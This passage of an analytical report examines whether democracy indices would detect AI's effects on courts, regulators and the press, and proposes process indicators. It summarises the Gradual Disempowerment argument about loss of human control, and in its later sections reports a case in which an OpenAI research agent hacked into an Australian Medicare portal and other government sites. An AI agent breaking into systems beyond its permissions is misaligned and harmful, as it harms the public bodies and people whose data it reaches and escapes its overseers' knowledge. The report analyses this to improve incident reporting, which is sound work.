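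The same study advises the EU and the United States not to classify a country's politicians as democrats or autocrats, because this can create new divisions within the opposition. Specific findings about a court or a broadcaster are less likely to do this than a label for a party or a whole country.

### Pressure on the indices and the loss of monitors

Once scores affect money and reputation, governments have a reason to change the scores instead of the conduct behind them. The easiest way is to call the publisher biased, as Hungary's government did in 2012. The charge can work even if it is false, because voters rarely read an index's methodology.

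Governments can also lobby the publishers of indices. In 2021 the World Bank ended *Doing Business*, its ranking of countries' business rules, after an outside investigation found irregular changes to the data for China and several other countries. The investigators reported that the Bank's leaders had pressed staff to improve China's position while seeking China's support for an increase in the Bank's capital. The ranking did not measure democracy, but the case shows that a publisher is vulnerable to pressure when the countries it rates also help to govern or finance it.

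The democracy indices differ in how exposed they are to such pressure. A government would find it hard to reach all the anonymous experts who answer a V-Dem question. Freedom House staff make the final decision on scores, so a lobbyist has fewer people to persuade there, though the published country reports would make an unexplained improvement in a score easier to spot.

A government can also respond to critical reports by imitating them. China's government publishes reports on human rights in the United States, partly to answer American reports on China. Readers who see two governments accuse each other may decide that all such reports are propaganda, which helps the government with more abuses to hide.

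Losing funding can stop a monitor's work more completely than criticism can. The United States government ended more than 90 percent of the US Agency for International Development's contracts in early 2025. Nord and colleagues write that the agency's dismantling led to operational and financial crises at many US-based civil society organisations. Machine Learning for Peace also stopped updating its monthly data, which covered 65 developing countries and were one of the few measures that could have shown a decline there within weeks. Readers now have to rely on the annual indices, which show a decline much later.

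V-Dem's institute in Gothenburg also reported a drop in staff, from 14 in January 2025 to 8 in March 2026. It gives no reason for the drop, which may be unrelated to the American cuts. Outside experts supply the ratings, but the smaller central staff still has to recruit them, check their answers and publish the scores by March.

The cuts affected both the warnings and the response to them. The agency had funded groups that defend courts, newspapers and elections, and had published research on how countries recover. Nord and Lindberg cite one of its 2023 reports for the finding that opposition coalitions seem to work best when they form early in a decline. If a monitor and the groups that would act on its findings depend on the same government, both can lose their funding in the same week.

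## Which effects of AI on oversight existing indices would register

Most of the damage to oversight described so far came from governments that wanted less of it. AI could weaken the same courts, watchdogs and newspapers without anyone intending it, for example by helping people send a regulator more complaints than its staff can read. Whether existing index scores would then fall depends on the questions each index's publisher asks.

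The evidence on AI has to be sorted by whether it shows that an institution corrects fewer mistakes than before (harm) or has only become more vulnerable (exposure). Most of the evidence from 2025 and 2026 shows exposure.

### Two warnings and the replies to them

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, argues that states serve their citizens largely because they need them. A government depends on its citizens' taxes, labour and willingness to serve as clerks and soldiers, which gives citizens leverage between elections. Governments that live on oil revenue need less from their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them. If AI did most of the work and produced most of the tax revenue, other governments could become less responsive too. Elections and oversight boards might continue but have less and less control over government.

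In *How AI Destroys Institutions* (2025), Woodrow Hartzog and Jessica Silbey, law professors at Boston University, call current AI systems "a death sentence for civic institutions". They argue that AI erodes expertise, short-circuits decisions and isolates people from one another. In an audit office, for example, junior staff who let a model read the accounts might never learn to recognise a false invoice. The office could publish more reports every year while fewer of its auditors could tell when the model was wrong.

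Andrew Perlman, dean of Suffolk University Law School, replies that such claims need a baseline ("relative to what?"). In an abstract reprinted in Indisputably's *Will AI Destroy Institutions?*, he objects that Hartzog and Silbey seem to compare AI with institutions as they ought to work. People who can't afford a lawyer have to choose between flawed help from AI and no help. An index can supply part of the baseline, because it lets readers compare an institution with its own past performance.

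*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) objects that scenarios of gradual decline include only feedback that makes matters worse. In practice, people also organise, protest and demand new laws. A sceptical post, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, similarly asks whether societies could deal with the problems as they emerge. Societies could do so only if somebody detects the problems in time.

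Defenders and critics of the paper also disagree about how visible a loss of control would be. In *Also very rough response*, an online exchange, one defender points out that the British state still acts in the name of a king who has little real power. A critic answers that English kings did not lose power quietly, since Charles I was executed and James II was deposed. Any index would register a conflict like that. A slow transfer of decisions that nobody resists would be much harder to detect, especially with an index that measured only formal powers.

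### Courts and agencies with more to read

*AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, working draft, March 2026) describes in more detail how AI could weaken institutions. It starts with the effort of writing a complaint, an appeal or a request for public records, which used to keep submissions to a number that officials could read. With AI, one person can produce thousands of different, plausible submissions with almost no effort, and many agencies are legally required to process them.

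Agencies can't easily filter out machine-written submissions. Detection software is less reliable once the text has been lightly edited, and a strict filter also turns away real citizens. Agencies may therefore introduce fees or complicated forms, which a trade association can handle more easily than a pensioner.

The best numbers come from the courts. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, of court decisions in which a party had relied on material that AI made up, usually citations of rulings that do not exist. It has grown quickly:

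| Date | Cases in the database | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| 25 May 2025 | 116, from 12 countries | Willison (2025) |
| 4 June 2026 | 1,545 | TinyApps' *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026) |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184, of which 1,492 in the United States | Vaquill |

The database gained about four cases a day between the first two dates and five a day between the last two. But some of the growth may come from judges and readers paying more attention, as with trackers of attacks on journalists. Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford Law School, warned that its sample of the American cases was not comprehensive and had gone out of date almost immediately.

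Another count suggests that growth in these errors has slowed in the United States. There were 25 in early 2025, 249 in the last quarter of that year and nearly as many in the first quarter of 2026, according to thenote.app's *AI Hallucinations Are Exploding In U.S. Courts, New Study Finds*. Lawyers may have become more careful, or judges may have stopped writing about every instance.

The harm in these cases is real but mostly small. Somebody had to search for a ruling that didn't exist, which took time from other work. Each case is also a successful correction, because somebody caught the error. Fabricated citations that nobody catches would do more damage, but the database can't include them.

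Specialist legal research tools that look up documents before answering still made things up 17 to 33 percent of the time, according to a 2025 article cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). Courts have begun to respond, as Jedlička would expect. The UNC Law Library also mentions a change to one American state's court rules that requires filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist.

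In the count reported by thenote.app, more than 60 percent of the American errors came from people without a lawyer. Some of them might never have sued without AI. AI can therefore help people contest a decision while also making it harder for the court to hear them.

The evidence on public comments and records requests is weaker. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' main example is from after the 2020 US election, when activists sent local election offices so many records requests that Maricopa County in Arizona had to divert staff from running elections. This shows that a flood of requests can overwhelm a public office, but it happened before ChatGPT existed. For machine-written comments, the draft explains a mechanism and proposes simulations to test how many a comment system can handle. The evidence therefore shows that both channels are exposed to AI, but not yet that AI has harmed them.

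### An independent regulator that corrects little

An invented example shows why a backlog is hard for the indices to register. A regulator can investigate 1,000 complaints a month. It receives 800, of which 160 describe real violations, and it finds all 160. Then AI makes complaining easy, and the regulator receives 4,000 complaints a month, of which 200 describe real violations. Its legal powers and budget have not changed, and no minister has interfered.

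If the staff choose complaints at random, they find only 50 of the 200 violations. If they take complaints in order of arrival, the backlog grows by 3,000 a month, and after a year a new complaint waits three years. The regulator's annual report might still look better, because the staff now complete 1,000 investigations a month instead of 800.

The same could happen to a court. V-Dem's ratings of judicial independence and compliance would probably not change, since judges would still decide freely and ministries would still obey their rulings. V-Dem's indicator for access to justice could fall, but only after its experts learned that people were giving up on their claims.

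The World Justice Project's Rule of Law Index is better suited to this case because it has separate sub-factors for unreasonable delay in civil courts and in administrative proceedings. The lawyers who answer its survey would notice longer waits, so those two scores could fall in the next edition. The overall score would hardly change, because each of the two has about as little weight as the sub-factor for independent auditing.

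The EU Justice Scoreboard would show AI's effects on courts more clearly, because it reports how long cases take. It has much less information about regulators, and none of the main indices counts the complaints a regulator has left unread.

AI could also help the regulator recover. Suppose it used software that picked out 80 percent of the complaints about real violations and wrongly picked out 20 percent of the rest. The staff could investigate the resulting 920 complaints. They would find 160 violations, as many as before the flood, but miss another 40. If the software favoured well-written complaints, many of those 40 would come from people who had written without help. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues warn that the errors of such a filter determine who gets heard.

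### Falsehoods that cost more to check than to make

Newspapers and election officials face a similar imbalance, because a convincing fake takes minutes to make but may take days to trace and refute. In January 2024, an estimated 25,000 voters in New Hampshire received calls in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice urged them to save their vote for November. According to Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, tracing the calls took an investigation across several states. Newspapers that spend time disproving fakes have less time to investigate other problems, such as stopped pensions.

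AI's effects on elections have so far been smaller than many people feared. *AI and Democracy* (George and Klaus 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, reports that some researchers think AI did not cause the widespread damage predicted for the many elections of 2024. The most serious counterexample is Romania, where a court annulled the first round of the presidential election after a Russian operation that reportedly used AI. The operation also used other digital tools, so we can't tell from this case how much difference AI made.

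Public worry about AI-generated content is weak evidence of harm. In a Carnegie survey of Californians in summer 2025, 57 percent were very concerned about deepfakes and other AI-generated content in elections, and only 8 percent were very confident they could tell real content from fake. These answers suggest exposure, but they don't show that anyone believed a fake or that a newspaper missed a story.

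V-Dem's experts rate how often governments and parties spread false information online. That score should fall if a ruling party spreads large amounts of AI-generated false information, though only with the usual delay of an annual index. It would probably not fall if anonymous businesses spread the same material to earn money from clicks. RSF's questionnaire covers smears against journalists, which are only a small part of the problem.

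Countries can also reduce the amount of fake content. When fake advertisements impersonating public figures spread in Taiwan, partly because of AI, the government convened 447 randomly selected citizens in 44 online rooms in 2024. An AI system combined their proposals the same day, and parliament passed a law making platforms liable for such advertisements. Impersonation ads fell by 94 percent within a year, according to Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues.

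### Decisions that nobody can audit

In the pension case, the ombudsman could demand the ministry's files and see that clerks had misspelled the names. If an AI system had instead rated each pensioner's risk of fraud, the file might contain only a number and a generated explanation.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues see three obstacles to checking such a decision. The explanation may not describe how the system reached its result, and an investigator cannot cross-examine a model under oath. A system can make millions of decisions where a caseworker makes hundreds, too many for anyone to review one by one. Finally, the supplier may refuse to disclose how the system works because it considers this a trade secret.

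AI use in government is already common. George and Klaus cite a 2024 survey by the consultancy Ernst & Young in which 64 percent of US federal employees and 51 percent of state and local employees said they used an AI application at least several times a week. This is only weak evidence of exposure, because an employee can use AI to draft a letter without letting it decide who receives a pension.

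An automated decision can also be easier to check than a human one. An auditor can rerun a case with only the applicant's name changed and see whether the result differs, but a caseworker who has already seen the file can't decide it afresh. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues recommend that public bodies keep detailed records that would make such tests possible. Whether AI makes decisions harder to audit therefore depends partly on what governments require when they buy a system.

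The indicators most likely to fall are V-Dem's rating of how rigorous and impartial the administration is and the World Justice Project's score for due process in administrative proceedings. They would probably fall late, because a person whose pension stops knows only about their own case. Experts may hear about the others only after a scandal, and until then the right of appeal would look intact to them.

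### Public bodies that depend on a few suppliers

A government that relies on AI depends on the companies that make the chips, run the data centres and develop the models, any of which could cut off access or change its terms. A model also reflects its developer's choices about which requests to refuse and how to present disputed questions. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues expect these choices to matter most where a public body lacks the skills to change them.

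The most troubling customer for correction capacity would be a regulator that used a company's model to investigate that company. The regulator would keep its power to impose fines but might hesitate to fine a supplier it could not replace for a year.

The evidence here shows only that countries are vulnerable. Most can't train the most advanced models themselves, and American export controls on chips show that a government can restrict access. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues acknowledge that models anyone can download and adapt reduce dependence on one developer, but governments still need chips to run them.

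Existing indices probably would not directly register a government's dependence on an AI supplier. V-Dem's question about outside control of domestic policy covers only other states, and an AI supplier is a company. The World Justice Project's score for enforcement of regulations might fall if a regulator became visibly timid, but an expert would have to notice investigations that never began, which is as hard as noticing stories that editors decided not to run.

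### Officials who might refuse an unlawful order

Governments need people to carry out their orders, and some of those people refuse. A clerk might refuse to stop the pension of a woman standing at the counter, or a police officer to fire on a crowd. *Gradual Disempowerment* treats this discretion as a check on both democratic and autocratic governments. It also notes that a government might want to automate such jobs because an AI system under its control doesn't challenge orders out of personal conviction.

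The argument is weaker because officials also use their discretion to take bribes or to ignore lawful orders they dislike, including court rulings. In the online exchange, the sceptic asks why the people in charge would not notice that they were losing control and change the systems' goals. That question is relevant to their own loss of control, but their ability to change the goals would do little to reassure citizens if the people in charge are giving the unlawful orders.

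There is little evidence of harm so far. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues describe autonomous military systems as largely still in development. The loss of officials who might refuse an unlawful order would also be hard to observe, because they rarely have to refuse one. A government could automate thousands of their posts over ten years without any change in its scores on existing indices. The scores would fall only when it gave an unlawful order and the systems obeyed.

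Some scores could rise in the meantime. *Gradual Disempowerment* says that a heavily automated state might have less crime and less petty corruption. On the Rule of Law Index, gains of 0.06 each for absence of corruption and for order and security would offset a fall of 0.12 in constraints on government, so the overall score would stay the same even though the country had lost much of its ability to stop its rulers.

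### The income of news organisations

AI can reduce news organisations' income by answering readers' questions directly. If a search engine summarises an article at the top of its results page, fewer people visit the newspaper's site, and the newspaper earns less from advertising and subscriptions. Any resulting job cuts would be especially damaging at local papers, which have few reporters.

Pew Research Center examined the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. The adults clicked on a search result in 8 percent of visits to Google pages with an AI summary and in 15 percent of visits to pages without one. The two kinds of search may have differed in other ways, and most searches are not for news. The figures therefore show that publishers are exposed to losing search traffic, but they do not measure how much income publishers have lost or how many investigations they have dropped.

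AI can also make reporting cheaper. In Bright Line Watch's forecasting tournament, an AI system found a large government contract for a political donor's company, work that might take a reporter days. But a newspaper still has to pay someone to check the finding and a lawyer to defend the story.

In the countries it covers, the Media Pluralism Monitor should be the first index to register a loss of media income, because it examines whether media companies are economically viable. RSF's economic indicator should also fall, though its overall score would move much less. V-Dem's question about criticism of the government concerns major outlets, so it might not register the closure of a hundred local papers if the national ones survived.

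### Where the scores would move

The table gives a judgment for each channel, based on what the publishers ask. "Early" means within about a year of the damage.

| Effect of AI | Evidence in 2025 and 2026 | Indicator most likely to fall | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too many submissions for courts | Small harms, growing exposure | World Justice Project's scores for delay; case lengths in the EU Justice Scoreboard | Early for the scores for delay; judicial independence would not fall |
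| Too many submissions for agencies | Exposure | World Justice Project's score for administrative delay | Early if lawyers deal with the agency, otherwise late |
| Fakes that are costly to check | Isolated harms, wide exposure | V-Dem's ratings of false information from governments and parties | Late, and never for most other sources |
| Decisions nobody can audit | Exposure | V-Dem's rating of impartial administration; World Justice Project's score for due process | Late, probably after a scandal |
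| Dependence on a few suppliers | Exposure | None directly | Probably never |
| Fewer officials who can refuse | Little evidence of either | None until an abuse occurs | Too late |
| Less income for news organisations | Exposure | Media Pluralism Monitor; RSF's economic indicator | Early in the Monitor, later in RSF's total |

The indices register AI's effects best when AI causes a problem they already measure, such as slow courts, and worst when it removes a safeguard that people seldom use. Even when early signs do appear, they are in sub-scores that few readers look at.

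### Why a falling score cannot be blamed on AI alone

A fall in one of these scores would not show that AI caused it, because the scores also respond to politics. American public bodies were using AI widely in 2025, when V-Dem's oversight scores for the United States fell steeply, but the dismissal of inspectors general and the passivity of Congress explain that fall. AI could also have contributed, but its effect would be too small to separate from the effects of politics.

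Political and technological causes can also reinforce each other. Return to the regulator that can handle 1,000 complaints a month and receives 800:

| Change | Complaints received | Capacity | Growth of the backlog per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 800 | 1,000 | 0 |
| The government cuts staff | 800 | 700 | 100 |
| AI increases complaints | 1,100 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Both | 1,100 | 700 | 400 |

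Each change alone would add 100 complaints to the monthly backlog. Together they would add 400, and 200 of those arise only because the changes coincide. No calculation can assign those 200 to the government or to AI alone. In practice this may not matter, because either hiring more investigators or reducing machine-written complaints would help.

In a Jotwell review of Hartzog and Silbey's article, the law professor Paul Horwitz similarly argues that trust in institutions in general, and commitment to their rules, had been declining long before AI, which he calls "an accelerant, poured over a house that's already on fire". If he is right, AI should do the most damage where institutions are already weak, and scores there would probably have fallen even without AI.

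Comparing countries would help only a little. Suppose heavy use of AI lowers a country's score by 0.01 in a year, while scores otherwise vary at random with a standard deviation of 0.03. A comparison of 60 heavy users with 119 other countries would have a standard error of about 0.005, so the effect would barely be distinguishable from chance. The heavy users would also mostly be rich countries, whose politics differ from those of the others. If rich democracies had lost 0.01 that year because voters elected leaders hostile to the courts, the comparison would give the same result.

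The pattern of changes across indicators can suggest why a court's scores fell. When a government attacks a court, independence or compliance usually falls. If only delay worsens, a surge in filings becomes a more plausible cause, but so does a quiet cut to the court's budget. Researchers would need filing and staffing numbers, which the scores don't include, to tell these two causes apart.

A comparison within one country would be more convincing. Suppose two court districts have the same laws and similar budgets, but one accepts claims online and the other requires paper. If the average wait rises from 8 to 14 months in the online district and from 8 to 11 in the paper district, something that affects both explains about three months of the increase. The other three months could be the effect of AI-assisted filing, if the online district didn't also lose judges or gain residents. A national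 index would combine the two districts into one score and hide the difference.

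## Indicators built to track AI's effects on oversight

Several groups have built indices specifically on AI or the internet, but few would show whether a regulator finds fewer violations than it did two years ago. Measuring that requires data on how courts, agencies and companies do their work, and nobody publishes most of that data yet.

### A pilot index of vulnerability

The most direct attempt so far is a pilot index that Coleman Snell and three colleagues released in 2026. It scores 27 countries on how vulnerable they are to backsliding that AI makes worse, and a higher score means less vulnerable. The index covers five "drivers" of political change:

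- **Economic inequality:** AI replaces workers, and governments come to depend less on taxing them.
- **Information environment:** Synthetic content and targeted propaganda make it harder to know what is true.
- **Elite defection:** AI concentrates wealth and breaks up the arrangements that kept elites working together.
- **State capacity:** AI develops faster than governments can regulate it, and companies exploit the gaps.
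- **Polarization:** Social media algorithms amplify outrage.

Snell and colleagues collected 29 indicators about AI and 88 about the general health of a democracy. They converted these to a common scale, combined them into the five drivers and took the mean. Scores ran from 28.6 for China to 86.2 for Denmark, and the top ten countries were all liberal democracies.

Like the Media Pluralism Monitor, this index measures exposure. Snell and colleagues argue that AI-driven backsliding may be harder to reverse than earlier kinds, so measuring the damage after it happens would be too late. That is a good reason to measure exposure, but readers can't conclude from Denmark's score of 86.2 that its courts are coping with AI-written filings, or from China's 28.6 that AI has made anything worse there. Testing the index would mean waiting to see whether low-scoring countries suffer more from AI than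 high-scoring ones with similar politics, and the sample of 27 countries contains few such pairs.

The general indicators, which make up three quarters of the 117, may also dominate the result. If every indicator counted equally, and the two groups varied independently and by the same amount across countries, the general indicators would account for about 90 percent of the variance in the total (0.75² compared with 0.25²). Snell and colleagues included them deliberately, so that an authoritarian state would score lower than a democracy with the same level of AI. But the success of the liberal democracies is therefore partly built into the index, and a reader who already had V-Dem's scores might learn little about AI from it.

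Min-max scaling would make scores hard to compare between years if the pilot became a yearly index. It gives the lowest country on each indicator 0 and the highest 100. If regulators' technical staff range from 0 to 40 per million people, a country with 12 scores 30. If a country with 60 then joins the sample, the first country's score drops to 20 although its staffing has not changed. Fixing the range in the first year would prevent this.

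The second is that a missing indicator doesn't count against a country. A government with scores of 80, 60 and 20 averages 53, but if it stops publishing the data behind the 20, its average rises to 70. Snell and colleagues limited this effect by capping missing data at 30 percent, but a government that hides figures about its own oversight would still benefit.

### Why New Zealand fell nine places

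With an ordinary (arithmetic) mean, a strong driver makes up for a weak one. Snell and colleagues also tried the geometric mean, which multiplies the five scores and takes the fifth root, so that one low score pulls the total down further. New Zealand fell from 10th to 19th. Two invented countries show how this can happen:

| Country | Scores on the five drivers | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
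|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80, 80, 80, 80, 40 | 72.0 | 69.6 |
| B | 70, 70, 70, 70, 70 | 70.0 | 70.0 |

Country A leads under the first formula but trails under the second. New Zealand resembles Country A, and its weak driver is polarization. If many countries have similar totals, losing two or three points can drop a country many places.

Polarization is also the driver that Snell and colleagues measured least well, because its indicators agree with one another much less than the indicators for the other four drivers do. New Zealand's rank therefore depends heavily on the least reliable data. Other changes to the method hardly affected the ranking.

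Neither formula is clearly right. Nobody has shown that the five drivers depend on one another as voting rights and honest counting do in V-Dem's index, or that calm politics can make up for a weak regulator.

The pilot also leaves out some of the most worrying effects on correction capacity, including unintended damage and the use of AI to replace officials who might refuse an unlawful order. It does not cover AI's benefits either, such as better fact-checking. Snell and colleagues list all of these as work for later versions.

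### Policies on paper and performance in practice

Four established projects cover related topics, and they differ most in whether they score a country's policies or what happens to its residents.

Freedom on the Net, Freedom House's annual survey of internet freedom, mostly scores what happens in practice. It rates obstacles to access, limits on content and violations of users' rights on a 100-point scale. *Seismic Shifts on the Global Internet* (Vesteinsson, 2026) reports that conditions worsened in 16 of 38 countries between June 2025 and May 2026 and improved in eight. Iran cut most of its population off from the internet for about 88 days, which severely reduced people's ability to detect and contest harms. The United States stayed at 73 points after losing three the year before.

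In V-Dem's digital society survey, country experts answer questions about online censorship, false information and the state's digital capacity. The most useful questions for this purpose are whether a government has enough skilled staff and resources to limit harm from cyberattacks and to regulate online content under existing law. These questions concern performance, but few outside experts know how many engineers a regulator employs.

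The AI and Democratic Values Index, by the Center for AI and Digital Policy in Washington, mostly scores commitments, such as endorsing international AI principles, setting up independent oversight of AI and giving people a legal right to algorithmic transparency. The Global Index on Responsible AI, first published in 2024, covers 138 countries. It scores government actions and the work of groups outside government as well as government frameworks, so it measures more than laws. But it counts a training course for judges as an action whether or not their rulings improve.

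| Index | Mainly scores | What it could show about AI and oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom on the Net | Practice, with some attention to laws | Censorship and arrests, including under new AI laws |
| V-Dem's digital society survey | Practice, as experts judge it | False information from governments; gaps in staff, if experts know of them |
| AI and Democratic Values Index | Policies on paper | Whether rights and oversight bodies exist |
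| Global Index on Responsible AI | Policies and government activity | Whether governments have started to act |
| Snell and colleagues' pilot | Exposure | Where AI might do the most damage |

Governments have passed laws against AI-generated impersonation and harassment, and according to Vesteinsson, officials abused some of them to restrict online expression. A country would gain points on an index of policies for passing such a law, but could lose points on Freedom on the Net if the police used it against a critic.

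Institutions' descriptions of themselves can mislead in the same way. The Australian National Audit Office noted that 82 percent of the government bodies it counted said they had a plan for responding to cyber incidents. Its auditors closely examined two agencies, one of them Services Australia, which runs the public health insurance scheme Medicare. They found the arrangements at both only "partly effective", according to GovTech Review's *Some agencies unprepared for a significant cyber incident* (2024). Two years later, an AI agent got into one of Services Australia's systems without anyone there noticing.

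### Eight process indicators

A process indicator measures how an institution does its work. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues argue that AI safety research needs to test whole institutions as well as models, because submissions that are harmless individually can together overwhelm an agency. They find that current rules, such as the EU's AI Act, deal mainly with individual uses of AI and offer few tools for measuring these combined effects.

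The eight indicators below are proposals for filling that gap. Each is a ratio, because an agency's growth alone can raise a raw count.

| Indicator | Numerator | Denominator | Data source | How someone could game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backlog per official | Cases open past their deadline | Full-time staff who decide cases | Case-management system and payroll | Close cases unread, or relabel them as enquiries |
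| Missed violations | Real violations found in a random sample of complaints the agency set aside | Complaints in the sample | Re-examination by an audit office | Keep some complaints out of the pool |
| Errors corrected on appeal | Automated decisions overturned on appeal | Estimated number of wrong automated decisions | Appeal records and an audited sample of decisions | Have a clerk sign every decision so that it no longer counts as automated |
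| Technical staff | Regulator's staff who can test an AI system without the supplier's help | AI systems the regulator oversees | Staff records, a skills test and a register of systems | Give existing staff new job titles |
| Replaceable suppliers | Essential AI services that a public body has run for a day without the usual supplier | All its essential AI services | Contracts and a yearly drill | Call very few services essential |
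| Press attendance | Council meetings and court hearings with an independent reporter present | Meetings and hearings checked | Visits on random days | Move important business into closed sessions |
| Days to disclosure | Total days from each AI incident to the first notice to the affected body | Known incidents that began in the same quarter | Companies' logs and an official register | Avoid looking for incidents |
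| Days to correction | Total days from each AI incident to a verified fix | The same incidents | Checks by a regulator | Count a temporary shutdown as a fix |

The indicator for appeals needs an estimate of wrong decisions because the usual figure, the share of appeals that succeed, can be high even when almost nobody gets a remedy. Suppose that in the pension case software stops 50,000 payments, 6,200 of them wrongly. If 500 people appeal and 400 win, 80 percent of appeals succeed, but this corrects only 6.5 percent of the errors. If the ministry then makes the form so complicated that only 100 people appeal, and 80 win, the success rate is still 80 percent, but the share of errors corrected falls to 1.3 percent.

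Counting technical staff requires a standard for who qualifies. When the Australian government announced a new AI regulator in November 2026, the Australian Computer Society asked the government to set capability requirements for people who test high-risk models. The society's chief executive asked, "Where are those people in the plan?", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). An index of policies could credit Australia for the regulator before the regulator had hired anyone.

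Publishing the indicators together makes them harder to game. An agency that closes complaints without reading them will reduce its backlog per official, but an auditor who samples the closed complaints will find more missed violations. A company can report a fast correction by calling a shutdown a fix, but the claim fails if the service comes back online with the same fault. Gaming would be hardest to spot where an institution controls both an indicator's numerator and its denominator, as a public body does when it decides which of its AI services are essential.

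### The Medicare portal case

The two indicators about time can be worked out for a real case. Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from a government health institute. It then hacked into Services Australia's Medicare statistics portal and retrieved public and non-public data. In its review, OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the government's response from nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages.

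| Event | Australian date | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| Agent enters the portal | 19 June | 0 |
| OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident | By 12 August | At most 54 |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia | 10 September | 83 |
| Services Australia takes the portal offline | 15 September | 88 |
| Prime Minister's office learns of the breach | 19 September | 92 |
| Government tells the public | 24 September | 97 |
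| Parliamentary committee questions OpenAI | 6 October | 109 |
| Government accepts 18 recommendations from a review | 10 November | 144 |

The time to disclosure was 83 days. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) dates the breach to 18 June, which is correct in American time, and the notice to 10 September, which is correct in Australian time, so subtracting one date from the other gives 84 days. A one-day error hardly matters here, but it would if the law required notice within 48 hours, so an official register should record times in a single time zone.

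For up to 54 of the 83 days, OpenAI did not know what its agent had done, and for at least 29 it knew but did not tell the agency. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told the parliamentary committee that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Better monitoring would help a company find out sooner what its agent had done, and a reporting deadline would shorten the time it then takes to tell those affected.

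The government added its own delays. OpenAI had sent its email to an inbox for tips from the public, where it went unread for almost 36 hours. Services Australia rated the incident as low impact, and Australia's AI Safety Institute, founded that year, heard nothing for nine days. The public found out 14 days after the email. During that time, Services Australia's head of information security wrote that he would seek OpenAI's agreement not to publish anything without mutual consent. An indicator that only tracked when the company notified the government would miss the delay in informing the public, so the register should also record when the public found out.

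Services Australia never detected the breach, so its own detection time is harder to express in days. Kwon agreed with the committee that the breach might not have come to light without OpenAI's email. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese promised an investigation into why government systems had missed it. The government has since received that review but published only the recommendations. The deputy prime minister said the full report shows that Australia has "really good cybersecurity protections", but outsiders can't check this claim.

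### When a correction counts as complete

Taking the Medicare portal offline on day 88 stopped further access but did not repair the faulty code. Services Australia formed a technical team to do that on day 91, so the time to a verified fix was longer than that. Correction capacity also includes changing the practice behind a harm. Part of that practice was that AI companies could decide for themselves whether and when to report a breach. According to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*, OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged this to parliament and said they would welcome a legal duty to report.

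Albanese has promised that duty, but the recommendation his government accepted is only to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). The government plans to introduce its AI bill in 2027. If the duty has to wait for that bill, the broader correction will have taken at least 196 days.

Some practices changed sooner. Kwon told the committee that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during training and tests, and that it had told the New South Wales government about a newer breach within 48 hours (KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*). The fall from 83 days to two is encouraging, but it is based on two incidents, and the second came while the company was under intense public pressure.

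Parliament contributed to the correction. The committee questioned OpenAI in public, though the company's head, Sam Altman, declined to appear, and a senator obtained the emails and text messages by requesting them. The police, however, had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

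The case also reveals three problems that would affect any statistics on AI incidents:

1. **What counts as one incident.** Kwon's company confirmed that its agents had accessed data in at least five federal and state government websites, some of it non-public. The deputy prime minister had said earlier that activity on three sites besides the Medicare portal appeared "entirely normal", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. A register could therefore list one incident or several.
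2. **When the clock starts.** If a legal deadline runs only from the day a company learns of an incident, the first 54 days of the Medicare case wouldn't count, and a company that never checked its logs would never be late. The indicator should run from the incident itself.
3. **Old incidents that surface late.** OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations worldwide and is reviewing tests back to November 2025. Suppose a company reports two new incidents after two days each and three old ones after 200 days. Its average for that quarter is 121 days, although its current practice is excellent.

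Grouping incidents by the quarter in which they began solves the third problem, but it always makes the newest quarter look best at first, because only the quickly reported incidents are known. That quarter's average will rise as slower reports arrive, so the publisher would have to keep every version of the data, as V-Dem's users must.

### What a trustworthy series would need

The first step is to establish a baseline, because a backlog of 100 overdue cases per official means little without knowing what is normal. Suppose the backlog averages 100 and varies by chance from quarter to quarter, with a standard deviation of 10. With eight earlier quarters as a baseline, one new quarter would have to reach about 121 to stand out from chance. An average over four new quarters would need to reach only about 112, but waiting for it would delay the warning by nine months.

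The baseline should also start before people began using AI to write complaints. An agency that starts counting in 2027 may treat an already inflated number of complaints as normal. Agencies can often reconstruct past backlogs, since case-management systems usually store the dates cases opened and closed, but nobody can now test how many of a regulator's staff could have examined an AI system in 2021. The audit office's 2024 report is a usable starting point for Services Australia's handling of cyber incidents because independent auditors wrote it before the breach.

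Some of the indicators come from complete records, so they have no sampling error, although they can still contain mistakes. Missed violations and wrong decisions have to be estimated from samples, and the uncertainty can be large. In the regulator example, the software sets aside 3,080 complaints a month, 40 of which describe real violations. An auditor who re-examined 300 of those complaints would find about four violations. The 95 percent interval would then be roughly 10 to 105 missed violations a month, which is too wide to show whether the software is getting worse. Re-examining 1,200 complaints would narrow it to roughly 23 to 67, at four times the cost.

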